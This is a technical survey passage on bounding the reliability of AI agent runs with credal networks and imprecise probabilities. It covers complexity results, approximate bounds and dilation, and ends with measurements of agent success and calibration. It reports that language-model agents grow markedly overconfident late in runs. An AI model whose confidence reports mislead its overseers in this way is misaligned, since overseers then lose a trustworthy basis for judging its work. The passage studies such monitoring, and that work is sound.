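Mauá and colleagues summarise the complexity of exact bounds as follows, where "polynomial" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

| Network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
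|---|---|---|
| One variable is the only parent of all the others | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Hidden Markov model, last hidden state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Hidden Markov model, other questions | Open in general | Polynomial |
| Tree without evidence | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree with evidence | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Polytree, two values per variable | Polynomial | Open |
| Polytree, up to three values per variable | NP-hard | NP-hard |
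| Any network of bounded treewidth | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any network | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

The table dates from 2014. *Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) reports that researchers have since found efficient algorithms for some of the other questions about hidden Markov models under strong independence.

The label in the last row, *NP^PP*, combines searching with counting. *PP* is a class of yes-or-no problems about majorities, such as whether more than half of the possible settings of a logical formula's variables make it true. NP^PP contains the problems that one could solve by guessing a solution and checking it using answers to PP problems. A typical example is to split a formula's variables into two groups and decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of the second. In a run, the first group would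 be the unknown facts and the second the chance events.

Mauá and Cozman explain that computing a bound involves the same two tasks: searching for the worst combination of extreme distributions, and computing probabilities in the Bayesian network that each combination gives, which is also hard in general. In a network of small treewidth, the second task is quick, so only the search is hard. Anyone who finds a bad combination can then show an overseer the risk with a short calculation. In general networks, even checking that calculation may take too long.

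### What an approximation can guarantee

If the list for the web service contains 200 numbers of 60 digits each, the gap between 2/3 and the true upper probability can be smaller than $10^{-120}$. No overseer needs that much precision, so it matters more in practice whether a fast algorithm can guarantee a modest error, such as 0.01.

In general, no algorithm can compute exact bounds in polynomial time unless P equals NP. *The Inferential Complexity of Bayesian and Credal Networks* (de Campos and Cozman, 2005) proved this for strong independence, even for polytrees of bounded treewidth. The difficulty comes from variables with many values.

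Suppose an agent serves one customer, drawn at random from $m$. Each customer's requirement names three facts about the system and is met if at least one of them is as the customer needs. All the facts are unknown. The chain's state records which customer is being served. The chain goes through the facts one by one and moves to the state "served" at the first fact that meets the requirement. Whatever the facts are, the probability of ending in "served" is the share of customers whose requirements are met.

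The upper probability is 1 exactly when all the requirements can be met together, and deciding whether they can is the 3-SAT problem. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish lists whose requirements can all be met from lists where at most slightly more than 7/8 can be met at once. It is therefore NP-hard to tell an upper probability of 1 from one of about 0.875.

Letting the agent serve several customers widens this gap. Suppose the chain remembers 20 customers, drawn at random with repeats allowed, and the run succeeds only if the same facts satisfy all of them. The upper probability is then either 1 or about $0.875^{20}=0.07$. The number of states is about $m^{20}$, which is very large but still polynomial in $m$. For any fixed error below 1/2, with enough customers, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error unless P equals NP. Swapping success and failure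 gives the same result for a guaranteed minimum reliability, which is either 0 or about 0.93 with 20 customers.

The situation is better if the variables have few values. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Updating Credal Networks*, give an approximation scheme for strong independence that works when both the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits. For a relative error $\varepsilon$, its running time is polynomial in the size of the network and in $1/\varepsilon$. If the true upper probability is $x^*$, the scheme returns a value $x$ with

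$$\frac{x^*}{1+\varepsilon}\;\le\;x\;\le\;x^* .$$

The returned value may be too low but never too high, so an overseer who wants a sound upper bound should multiply it by $1+\varepsilon$. It helps to apply the scheme to failure instead of success. If it returns 0.02 for the upper probability of failure with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true value is at most 0.022, and the run's reliability is at least 0.978.

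The scheme removes variables one at a time and keeps a collection of candidate tables, each from a different combination of extreme distributions. When two tables agree closely in every entry, it discards one. For the web service's 200 changes, a program could keep just one of any group of pairs $(a,b)$ that lie within a factor of 1.00005 of each other. It would store about 28,000 pairs at a time instead of up to $2^{200}$. The accumulated error in $a$ and $b$ would be about 1%, which puts the result within 0.004 of the true upper probability.

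This doesn't contradict the result of de Campos and Cozman. The number of candidate tables the scheme may have to keep is polynomial, but the exponent grows with the number of entries in a table. The web service has only three states however long the list is, whereas the other chain needs a state for every customer. Whether an overseer can use the scheme therefore depends on whether a few values at each step can describe what matters about the run so far.

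The scheme runs in polynomial time but wasn't fast in practice. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon tested it on random networks of 10 to 30 variables, with a limit of 12 hours and 2 GB of memory per problem. They compared it with their own exact method, which keeps every table that might matter, and with an earlier method based on integer programming. On polytrees with 20 four-valued variables and two distributions per credal set, the exact method solved every problem, with a median time of 39 seconds, while integer programming solved none. With four distributions per set, the exact method solved 6% and integer programming 36%. The approximation scheme, with a permitted error of 10%, solved the same shares as the exact method in both groups, and its median time in the first group was 32 seconds. The exact method already discards many tables, and looking for nearly equal ones takes time.

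### One unknown in many steps

So far, each unknown has entered the chain at only one step. But an agent may have the same blind spot throughout a run, or depend on the same undocumented setting at steps 3, 8 and 17. Sharing unknowns in this way can make even rough bounds hard to compute, and this can happen without many-valued states that store information from earlier steps.

Take a list of requirements again, each met if at least one of three statements has the truth value it needs. Each statement $i$ has an unknown probability $x_i$ between 0 and 1. The run goes through the requirements in order and makes up to three attempts at each, one per statement. An attempt succeeds with probability $x_i$ if the requirement needs statement $i$ to be true, and with probability $1-x_i$ if it needs the statement to be false. If all three attempts at a requirement fail, the run fails. Every attempt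 that uses statement $i$ has the same $x_i$ but a new random draw.

If all the requirements can be met together, setting each $x_i$ to 0 or 1 accordingly makes the run succeed with certainty. If they can't, no choice of probabilities gives the run more than a 37% chance. To see why, let $f_j$ be the probability that all attempts at requirement $j$ fail. Imagine drawing every statement once, true with probability $x_i$. Each draw violates at least one requirement, so the expected number of violations, which is the sum of the $f_j$, is at least 1. Therefore

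$$R=\prod_j(1-f_j)\;\le\;e^{-\sum_j f_j}\;\le\;e^{-1}\approx0.37 .$$

Going through the list five times lowers this limit to $e^{-5}$, which is below 0.01. A polynomial-time method that bounded the reliability of such runs to within 0.4 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

This run is a *parametric Markov chain*, one whose transition probabilities are formulas in shared unknowns. The same difficulty arises in *non-rectangular* robust Markov decision processes, whose credal sets are not separate. Even evaluating a fixed plan for these processes can be NP-hard, since the run above is a decision process with only one action in each state. Treating the attempts as unrelated gives a sound but useless upper probability of 1 for every list.

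The construction needs many shared unknowns, each of which helps at some steps and hurts at others. If raising each unknown always helps, setting them all to their lowest values and then all to their highest gives the exact bounds. With one or two shared unknowns, a program can try a fine grid of values. If each step uses the unknown rate once, changing the rate by $\delta$ changes the probability of any outcome of an $n$-step run by at most $n\delta$. For a rate between 0.4 and 0.6, a grid of about 1,000 values therefore gives bounds for 20 steps with an error of about 0.002. Two unknown rates would need about a million combinations, and ten would need $10^{30}$.

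Links within a single step are less of a problem, because each choice still affects only one step and so the approximation scheme still works. Computing exact bounds can still be intractable, however. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Discrete Probabilistic Reasoning Tasks* (Mauá, 2013) proves that it is NP-hard in a plain chain of three-valued variables if the distribution chosen for one state restricts the choice for another state at the same step. The web service example has this kind of restriction when its input is not a separate variable.

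### Steps linked by logic

An overseer may have no network, only probabilities for various statements about the run. Suppose the log file is up to date with probability 0.95, and the statement "the log is out of date or the diagnosis is right" also has probability 0.95. If nothing is known about how these statements depend on each other, the diagnosis is right with probability between 0.90 and 0.95. The lower bound holds because the diagnosis is right whenever both statements are true, and at least one of them is false with probability at most 0.10. The upper bound holds because the second statement is true whenever the diagnosis is right, so the diagnosis can't be more probable than that statement.

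*Probabilistic satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether any probability distribution agrees with a given list of probabilities for logical statements. A related problem is to find the lowest and highest probabilities that the list allows for a further statement. Both are linear programs with one unknown for each way of assigning true or false to the underlying facts, so fifty facts give about $10^{15}$ unknowns.

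Deciding whether any probability distribution satisfies a set of requirements is NP-hard because 3-SAT is a special case. If every requirement has probability 1, such a distribution exists exactly when the requirements can all be true together. Approximating the bounds with an error below 1/2 is also NP-hard. Without any premises, the upper bound on a statement's probability is 1 if the statement can be true and 0 if it can't, so the approximation would be enough to decide whether it can be true.

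Probabilistic satisfiability is nevertheless in NP, so it is easier in the worst case than general credal networks unless NP and NP^PP are the same. If any distribution agrees with $k$ given probabilities, one exists that uses at most $k+1$ patterns, and such a short list is easy to check. Independence makes credal networks harder because it forces a distribution to spread over exponentially many patterns, which must be added up to compute a probability. The Fréchet bounds avoid both difficulties because they cover one simple statement, that all the steps are correct, for which the linear program has a closed-form solution.

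### Treewidth and the refuted hypothesis

Small treewidth makes inference in Bayesian networks fast. If every variable has $D$ values and the treewidth is $w$, the standard method uses tables of up to $D^{w+1}$ entries, and its running time grows linearly with the length of the chain. With 100 values per variable and treewidth 3, a table has up to $10^8$ entries.

In 2010, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, showed that no method for arbitrary networks could do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. Let $s$ be the size of the network's description and $f$ any computable function of its graph. They proved that an algorithm with a running time of

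$$f(\text{graph})\cdot s^{\,o(w/\log w)}$$

would refute the hypothesis. In other words, the exponent of $s$ would have to grow almost as fast as the treewidth.

The proof starts from constraint satisfaction, where the task is to give each variable a value so that certain pairs of variables have permitted combinations. It makes the variables random, with equally likely values, and adds a yes-or-no variable for each constraint. A sequence of "and" variables then combines the constraints, and the last one is true with positive probability exactly when a solution exists. The sequence follows the tree of groups, which raises the treewidth by at most three, whereas a single "and" variable with all the constraints as parents could raise it enormously. Because the increase is so small, a known lower bound for constraint satisfaction carries over to inference.

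The theorem is still correct, but it no longer establishes its conclusion because the hypothesis it assumes was refuted in October 2026. An internal model at Anthropic found the core of the company's refutation on 16 October without human input, and OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm runs in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ times a polynomial in the numbers of variables and clauses.

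Small treewidth is still sufficient for fast inference, but it is less clear whether it is necessary. Part of the argument may be recoverable, because Kwisthout and colleagues' construction also carries over hardness results that rest on other assumptions. In 2007 Martin Grohe proved a related theorem about constraint satisfaction. It assumes that no algorithm can find $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people in a time that grows with $n$ only as a fixed power, however large $k$ is. The refutation does not settle that assumption.

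The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results still hold, and the new algorithms don't speed up PARTITION. PARTITION is a special case of Subset Sum, for which the best algorithms still take about $2^{n/2}$ operations. *Computational Complexity* explains that translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new method to help. For the web service with 200 changes and long numbers, $2^{n/2}$ is about $10^{30}$ operations.

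In theory, the new algorithms can do inference in some Bayesian networks in less than exponential time. Each variable must have two values and few parents, and the probabilities must have a fixed number of digits. One can then write inference as a 3-SAT counting problem whose size is proportional to the number of variables, which the algorithms can solve because they also count solutions. In practice, OpenAI's algorithm doesn't help, because by Szeider's calculation it is still exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer.

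## Faster approximate bounds and how wide they become

When exact bounds take too long to compute, an overseer has to use approximate ones. No fast method can guarantee a small error for every run unless P equals NP, but some methods guarantee the direction of the error.

### The direction of the error

For run reliability, the dangerous mistake is a lower bound that is too high. Outer bounds never make it, but inner bounds can.

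Sampling produces inner bounds. In the running example, suppose a program draws each of the 20 survival factors at random between 0.95 and 0.99, multiplies them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The smallest and largest products will typically be about 0.46 and 0.64, while the exact interval is 0.358 to 0.818. The product comes near 0.358 only when all 20 factors are close to 0.95, which almost never happens by chance. Even with a million draws, the smallest product is typically about 0.42.

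A point estimate can err in either direction. Multiplying the midpoints gives 0.544, which is 0.19 too high if every factor is 0.95 and 0.27 too low if every factor is 0.99. Some interval methods have the same problem. *Generalized Loopy 2U*, by Antonucci, Zaffalon and colleagues, converts any credal network into one with binary variables and then computes approximate bounds quickly, but those bounds can be too wide or too narrow.

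An inner bound becomes safe if the size of its error is known, as with the approximation scheme for networks of small treewidth.

### Replacing intervals with mass functions

Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, test a method of computing outer bounds on chains, where they can compare the results with exact answers. The method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents uncertainty with *mass functions*. A mass function divides a total of 1 among sets of values. Mass on a single value works like ordinary probability, and mass on a larger set is probability that belongs somewhere in that set, but it is unknown where. A step confidence between 0.95 and 0.99 becomes a mass of 0.95 on "correct", 0.01 on "wrong" and 0.04 on the set of both. The lower probability of an event is the total mass on sets inside it,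 and the upper probability is the total mass on sets that overlap it.

To move one step along a chain, the method computes the lower probability of each new value $b$ as

$$\underline{p}(b)=\sum_{V} m(V)\prod_{a\in V}\underline{p}(b\mid a),$$

where $V$ runs over the sets of values of the previous variable. Take the earlier coding example, in which working code stays working with probability 0.95 to 0.99 and the agent repairs broken code with probability 0.3 to 0.5. If the code works now with probability between $L$ and $U$, the lower probability that it works after the next step is

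$$0.95\,L+0.3\,(1-U)+(0.95\times0.3)\,(U-L).$$

The last term covers the mass on "working or broken", which counts towards working code only if the step would lead there from both states. The method treats these as independent events. The exact calculation uses the worse state, so it has 0.3 where this formula has 0.285. After 20 steps from working code, the method gives 0.852 to 0.982, close to the exact 0.857 to 0.980. But with more values per variable, the products have more factors and can fall much further below the exact figure.

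Several mass functions can match the same intervals, and some give unsound bounds. In Sangalli and colleagues' counterexample, a variable has four values, each with probability between 0.2 and 0.3. Given each of these values in turn, the next variable takes the value of interest with probability at least 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The exact lower bound is 0.52, reached when the first two values have probability 0.3 each and the last two 0.2 each. A mass function with 0.2 on each single value, 0.1 on the first two values together and 0.1 on the last two together reproduces all four intervals, but the formula then gives 0.54. This bound is too high because the mass function adds information by fixing the total probability of the first two values at 0.5, whereas the intervals allow up to 0.6.

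Sangalli and colleagues avoid this with what they call the *standard good mass*. It puts each value's lower probability on that value alone and divides the remainder between the whole set and the sets that leave out exactly one value. They prove that the resulting bounds always contain the exact ones, for chains of any length. For a variable with $n$ values, this mass function exists if

$$\sum_i \overline{p}_i+(n-2)\sum_i \underline{p}_i\;\ge\;n-1 ,$$

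where $\underline{p}_i$ and $\overline{p}_i$ are the lower and upper probabilities. If the condition fails, a program can raise some of the upper probabilities until it holds, and the bounds remain sound. In the counterexample the left side is 2.8 and the right side is 3. Raising the last two upper probabilities from 0.3 to 0.4 fixes this and gives a lower bound of 0.503, safely below 0.52.

A second version of the method tailors the mass function to the question, using linear programming to find the one that gives the tightest bound. It excludes the kind of set that caused the counterexample. Sangalli and colleagues compare the two versions on an urn with balls of four colours. Someone draws a ball and tosses a biased coin of the same colour, and the example gives only ranges for the probability of each colour and the bias of each coin. The exact lower probability of heads is 0.328, and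 the tailored version gives 0.286. The paper reports 0.253 for the standard version, although its own formula gives about 0.269 with these inputs.

They then generated random probability intervals and measured how much wider the computed intervals were than the exact ones after one step:

| Values per variable | Standard version | Tailored version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
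| 4 | 39% | 29% |
| 5 | 49% | 30% |
| 6 | 55% | 31% |
| 8 | 60% | 32% |

The excess width grows along the chain. In chains of ten variables, it levelled off at about 40% when each variable had two values. With five values, the intervals were about twice as wide as the exact ones. Random intervals tend to be wide, so Sangalli and colleagues also tested chains of 20 five-valued variables in which no conditional interval was wider than a limit $\varepsilon$. The tailored version almost never produced an interval wider than $3\varepsilon$. The standard version did much worse, because narrow inputs fail the condition more often and the program has to keep widening them.

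Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the method often gives intervals too wide to be practical, except on chains of binary variables or in the tailored version. The method isn't needed for chains, because exact bounds there take only a few operations per step. They suggest that it may also work well on more complex binary networks, but they leave this open, and results from chains are limited evidence for it.

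### Relaxing the assumptions

Solving an easier problem that allows more distributions can also give an outer bound. Suppose two agents each choose network port A or B, and the run fails if they choose the same port. Each chooses A with probability between 0.3 and 0.6. Under strong independence, the upper probability of failure is $0.3^2+0.7^2=0.58$.

Epistemic irrelevance requires only that each agent's probability stay in its range whatever the other agent chose. A linear program with four unknowns, one for each pair of choices, then gives an upper probability of about 0.657. This is an outer bound for the original problem because every distribution that satisfies strong independence also satisfies epistemic irrelevance.

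In trees with evidence, this relaxation makes the bound quick to compute, but it can be useless, as in the earlier example of a failure with three possible causes. De Bock notes that existing algorithms for epistemic irrelevance all focus on exact computation, so approximate ones still need developing.

Whether 0.657 is an approximation depends on what the overseer knows. If they can't justify strong independence and can claim only that each range holds whatever the other agent does, then 0.657 is the exact bound, and 0.58 is an inner bound that understates the risk.

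Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, relax a different constraint. They translate the network into a circuit of additions and multiplications in which the same unknown probability can appear in many places. Their program lets each occurrence take its own value, so it can work through the circuit once and choose the worst value at each point. They prove that this amounts to letting each unknown depend on all earlier variables. In the port example, the second agent's probability of choosing A may then be 0.6 if the first chose A and 0.3 if the first chose B. The bound is

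$$0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.7=0.67 .$$

The order of the variables affects the bounds, so trying several orders can tighten them. The running time is proportional to the size of the circuit, which can be very large.

### Searching for the worst case

The most popular inner methods search for a bad member of the credal set. *Approximate credal network updating by linear programming with applications to decision making* (Antonucci, Polpo de Campos and colleagues, 2015) fixes the probabilities of every variable except one, which leaves a linear program. It solves the program, keeps the solution and repeats with another variable. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos, 2012) does much the same with one credal set at a time, choosing the extreme distribution that gives the worst result while holding the others fixed. The search must end because no change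 makes the result less extreme and there are finitely many combinations of extreme distributions.

The search can stop before it finds the worst case. In the port example, suppose it starts with both agents choosing A with probability 0.6, which gives a failure probability of 0.52. Changing either probability to 0.3 lowers this to 0.46, so the search stops. Changing both to 0.3 would raise it to 0.58, but the search changes only one at a time. Restarting from other points often helps but doesn't guarantee finding the worst case.

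An inner bound can still justify rejecting a run, but not accepting one. The search returns a set of probabilities under which the run fails 52% of the time, so an overseer who tolerates at most 50% can reject the run immediately.

Cabañas and Antonucci (2021), in *CREPO*, get an inner bound by simplifying the credal sets during an otherwise exact calculation. Whenever a set has more than $k$ extreme distributions, their program repeatedly replaces the two closest with their midpoint until $k$ are left. On small random networks, it ran 87 times as fast as the exact method with $k=10$, and its root mean square error was 0.0011. With $k=5$, it was 147 times as fast and the error was 0.0045.

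### Bracketing the exact answer

The gap between an inner and an outer bound on the same quantity is the most that either can be off. In the port example, the search gives 0.52 and the circuit method gives 0.67, so the exact upper probability lies between them and neither figure is off by more than 0.15. An overseer can compare the two bounds for any run, even when nobody can compute the exact answer. If both figures fall on the same side of the overseer's threshold, more precision would not change the decision.

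da Rocha and colleagues pair their local search with an outer method for polytrees. An older algorithm, A/R, passes probability intervals from variable to variable. Their improved version, A/R+, converts the intervals back into credal sets wherever it has to combine them, which loses less information. In three groups of random networks, this cut the average relative error of an upper probability from between 15% and 38% to between 1% and 4%. In one problem with $3^{50}$ combinations of extreme distributions, local search was 0.2% below the exact upper probability and A/R+ was 1.5% off.

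If the gap is too wide, *branch-and-bound* can close it. A program picks one credal set, treats each of its extreme distributions as a separate case, and computes an outer bound for each case. It discards any case whose outer bound is no worse than the worst example already found, and splits the others further. In the port example, fixing the first agent's probability at 0.6 gives at most 0.52, and fixing it at 0.3 gives at most 0.58, which is the exact answer. For the problem with $3^{50}$ combinations, about $7\times10^{23}$, the program found the exact answer after examining 4,634 of them. The worst case can still take exponential time, and da Rocha and colleagues report that they could usually handle polytrees of only up to ten variables.

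Wijk and colleagues compared inner and outer methods on the CREPO networks. For 768 questions, they could also compute the exact upper probability:

| Method | Type of bound | Average error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | Exact | 0 | 626 ms |
| Iterated linear programming | Inner | −0.0523 | 384 ms |
| Greedy search | Inner | −0.0432 | 46 ms |
| Circuit relaxation | Outer | +0.0018 | 2 ms |
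| Circuit relaxation, 30 variable orders | Outer | +0.0015 | 209 ms |

(The circuit-based times leave out building the circuits, which took 6 ms for one order and 618 ms for 30.)

The outer bound was the fastest and most accurate method, so soundness required very little sacrifice in speed or accuracy on these networks. The exact method ran out of memory on another 192 questions. On those, the average gap between the best outer bound and iterated linear programming was again about 0.053. On a medical network with 70 variables and an added decision rule, the gap between the outer bound and greedy search was 0.092. A gap alone doesn't show how much of the error comes from each bound. Results on the solvable questions suggest that most of it comes from the inner bound, but the outer bound may be looser on harder networks.

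Two papers disagree about the error of iterated linear programming. Cabañas and Antonucci report a root-mean-square error of 0.0058 on CREPO, which is below the other paper's average error, but a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average error on the same questions. They also found the method 32 times as fast as the exact calculation, while the average times in the table differ by a factor of less than two. The two papers must have measured different questions, settings or quantities. Relying on either paper's figures for new runs is a risk, which an overseer can avoid by computing an outer bound for each run.

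### Exact bounds that widen with evidence

An interval can be wide even without approximation, because exact bounds can widen when someone learns a new fact. Sometimes they widen whatever the fact turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of this last effect, called *dilation*, in 1993.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin X and, independently, a coin Y that lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$, then reports only whether the results match. Before the report, the probability that X landed heads is exactly 1/2. The results match with probability $\theta/2+(1-\theta)/2=1/2$, and both are heads with probability $\theta/2$. The probability that X landed heads is therefore $\theta$ if they match and $1-\theta$ if they differ. Since $\theta$ could be anything from 0 to 1, either report widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole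 interval from 0 to 1.

Dilation looks like a defect. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) examines how dilation affects decisions. Suppose an event has a known probability of 1/3. Someone who always predicts that it won't happen is wrong a third of the time. If an observation dilates the probability to the interval from 0 to 1, the prediction with the best worst case is a random guess, which is wrong half the time, so they would have done better to ignore the observation.

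Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, reply that dilation is not a flaw in imprecise probability. It can happen only if the available evidence doesn't rule out dependence, in the ordinary sense, between the event and the observation. In the example, X is independent of Y, so seeing Y itself would leave the probability for X at 1/2. But X is not independent of the report. Heads on X makes a match more likely if $\theta$ is above 1/2 and a mismatch more likely if $\theta$ is below 1/2, and $\theta$ is unknown. On this view, the initial 1/2 is precise only because it doesn't involve the unknown coin, and the report makes that coin relevant.

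Others attribute dilation to the updating rule. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that Dempster's rule, which combines mass functions, leaves the interval unchanged in cases where the usual generalisation of Bayes' rule dilates it. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which an interval narrows whatever one learns. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study rules that allow such narrowing. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) instead adds confidences about confidences and claims that dilation effectively disappears at the highest level, though this claim depends partly on a conjecture.

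Pedersen and Wheeler's reply is the most convincing for an overseer who wants soundness. If $\theta$ is 0.1, X lands heads in only 10% of the cases in which the coins match. Dempster's rule still gives exactly 1/2 for those cases, so its answer is not an outer bound. X lands heads half the time overall, whatever $\theta$ is, so ignoring the report is sound as a policy for all cases together, but it guarantees nothing about the matching cases alone.

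Dilation can also come from the choice of independence concept. De Cooman and colleagues give an example with a chain of three states, in which only the probabilities for the last state are imprecise. Once the middle state is known, also observing the last state doesn't change the probability of the first state under strong independence, but makes it less precise under epistemic irrelevance.

The same effect can make a second opinion on an agent's work useless. Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.97, and a reviewer, whose errors are independent of the agent's, answers the same question. If nothing is known about the reviewer's accuracy, the probability that the agent is right dilates from 0.97 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, whether or not the two agree. If the reviewer is known to be right with probability between 0.5 and 0.9, agreement gives a range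 of 0.970 to 0.997 and disagreement gives 0.782 to 0.970. The estimate becomes less precise either way, but agreement can no longer lower the probability that the agent is right, nor can disagreement raise it. A better algorithm could not make up for lacking this information about the reviewer.

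## What has been measured in language-model agents

Every method so far assumes the step confidences are known. For a language-model agent, they have to come from asking the model, reading its internal signals, or counting successes in past runs. Measurements of agents show how reliable these confidences are and which assumptions about dependence are realistic.

### Success against task length

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks an agent completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of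 Frontier AI Models* now also gives 80% horizons, based on over a hundred software tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR estimates both horizons from a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length.

The simplest model of such data is a *constant hazard*. It says that an agent that hasn't failed yet fails with the same probability $\lambda$ in each unit of work, so every survival factor is $1-\lambda$ and

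$$R=(1-\lambda)^T .$$

Toby Ord proposed a constant-hazard model for METR's data in 2025. Comparing the 80% and 50% horizons tests the model, because under a constant hazard the 80% horizon must be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 1.3 min | 37 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
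| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

(The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and those for Opus 4.6 date from February 2026.)

All three models do worse on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict from their 50% horizons. Noise may explain part of the mismatch. METR (2026) notes that the latest models fail relatively few tasks in its suite, which leaves little data for estimating their 50% horizons. The forum discussion *METR Time Horizons* also suggests measurement noise as a possible reason why the 50% and 80% horizons have diverged after long moving together. But GPT-4's 50% horizon was already about 6.5 times its 80% horizon, while a constant hazard predicts a ratio of 3.1.

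Differences between tasks could explain the pattern even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose the survival factor is 0.99 per unit of work for half of all tasks and 0.90 for the other half. Average success is 0.63 after 10 units. A constant hazard fitted to that figure predicts 0.39 after 20 units and 0.01 after 100, but the true averages are 0.47 and 0.18. The hazard seems to fall over time because easy tasks make up a growing share of the surviving runs.

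The choice of curve matters a lot to an overseer who needs high reliability. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. A constant hazard fitted to that horizon gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while the logistic curve through both of METR's points gives about 7 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and the 50% horizon doesn't help to choose between them.

METR measures task length in human working time, so its data don't show how accuracy changes from one step to the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studies this with a synthetic task that gives the model the plan and the necessary knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the plan. Accuracy per step falls as the run goes on, partly because models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models have this problem too, but models that reason before answering largely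 avoid it.

This effect begins only after an agent's first mistake. If a run needs every step to be correct, it has already failed by then, so the effect cannot change its outcome. The effect lowers the marginal success rates of later steps but does not change the survival factors. It does harm in runs where the agent could still repair its first mistake.

### Stated confidence against the step number

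Lin and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on confidence during a run. At each step, they asked agents for their confidence in the current action and for the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared these answers with a baseline, a logistic regression fitted to other runs with the step number as its only input.

HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles. The agent could search or answer, and had at most six steps. Qwen2.5-32B got 65.7% of 300 questions right, usually in three steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 71.7% of the same questions right. The long runs used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent does chores in at most 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B completed 51.4% of 512 episodes, taking 33.5 steps on average, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 31.7% of 416 episodes, taking 38.3 steps on average.

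The table scores each way of predicting success by *calibration error* and *AUROC*. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed success rates after sorting forecasts into bins. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Forecast | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
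|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.293 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step count predicts success much better than the agent's own forecast. Llama's forecasts tend to be higher for its failures than for its successes, so ranking episodes by them is worse than ranking at random. The step count is informative because successful episodes end early, while failing ones run on towards the limit. Episodes of the easiest type took 16.3 steps on average and succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 46.1 steps and 13.5% for the hardest.

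The HotpotQA results are less clear. Qwen's stated probability ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With Gemini, whose runs averaged only 2.7 steps, the step number was no better than guessing (0.495). Both the stated probability and the product of step confidences ranked Gemini's runs better, but their calibration errors were more than 0.2 higher than the baseline's. Whether an agent's stated confidence adds anything therefore has to be checked for each model and task.

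The baseline has to use the current step number. The final number of steps predicts success even better, but it isn't known until the run ends. A method tested on completed runs can look good simply because its score depends on their length.

### Overconfidence late in the run

The calibration errors in the table pool all the steps at which the agents made forecasts. Lin and colleagues also subtracted the observed success rate from the average forecast separately for early and late steps, so a positive difference means overconfidence.

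| Run | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.301 | +0.832 |

(Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 forecasts.) All four models became much more overconfident towards the end, when an overseer most needs a warning. In the HotpotQA runs with Qwen, for example, the agent gave itself a 49% chance of success on average at step 1, and 65.7% of runs succeeded. At step 6 it gave itself 45%, but only 13.3% of the runs that got that far succeeded. In effect, the agent did not treat its slow progress as a sign that it was likely to fail.

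On ALFWorld, Qwen was underconfident about single steps, although its forecast for the whole task was far too high. Its step confidence was 0.225 below its actual rate of correct steps early on and 0.311 below it at the end. An overseer therefore has to check step confidence and task forecasts separately.

### How strongly steps depend on one another

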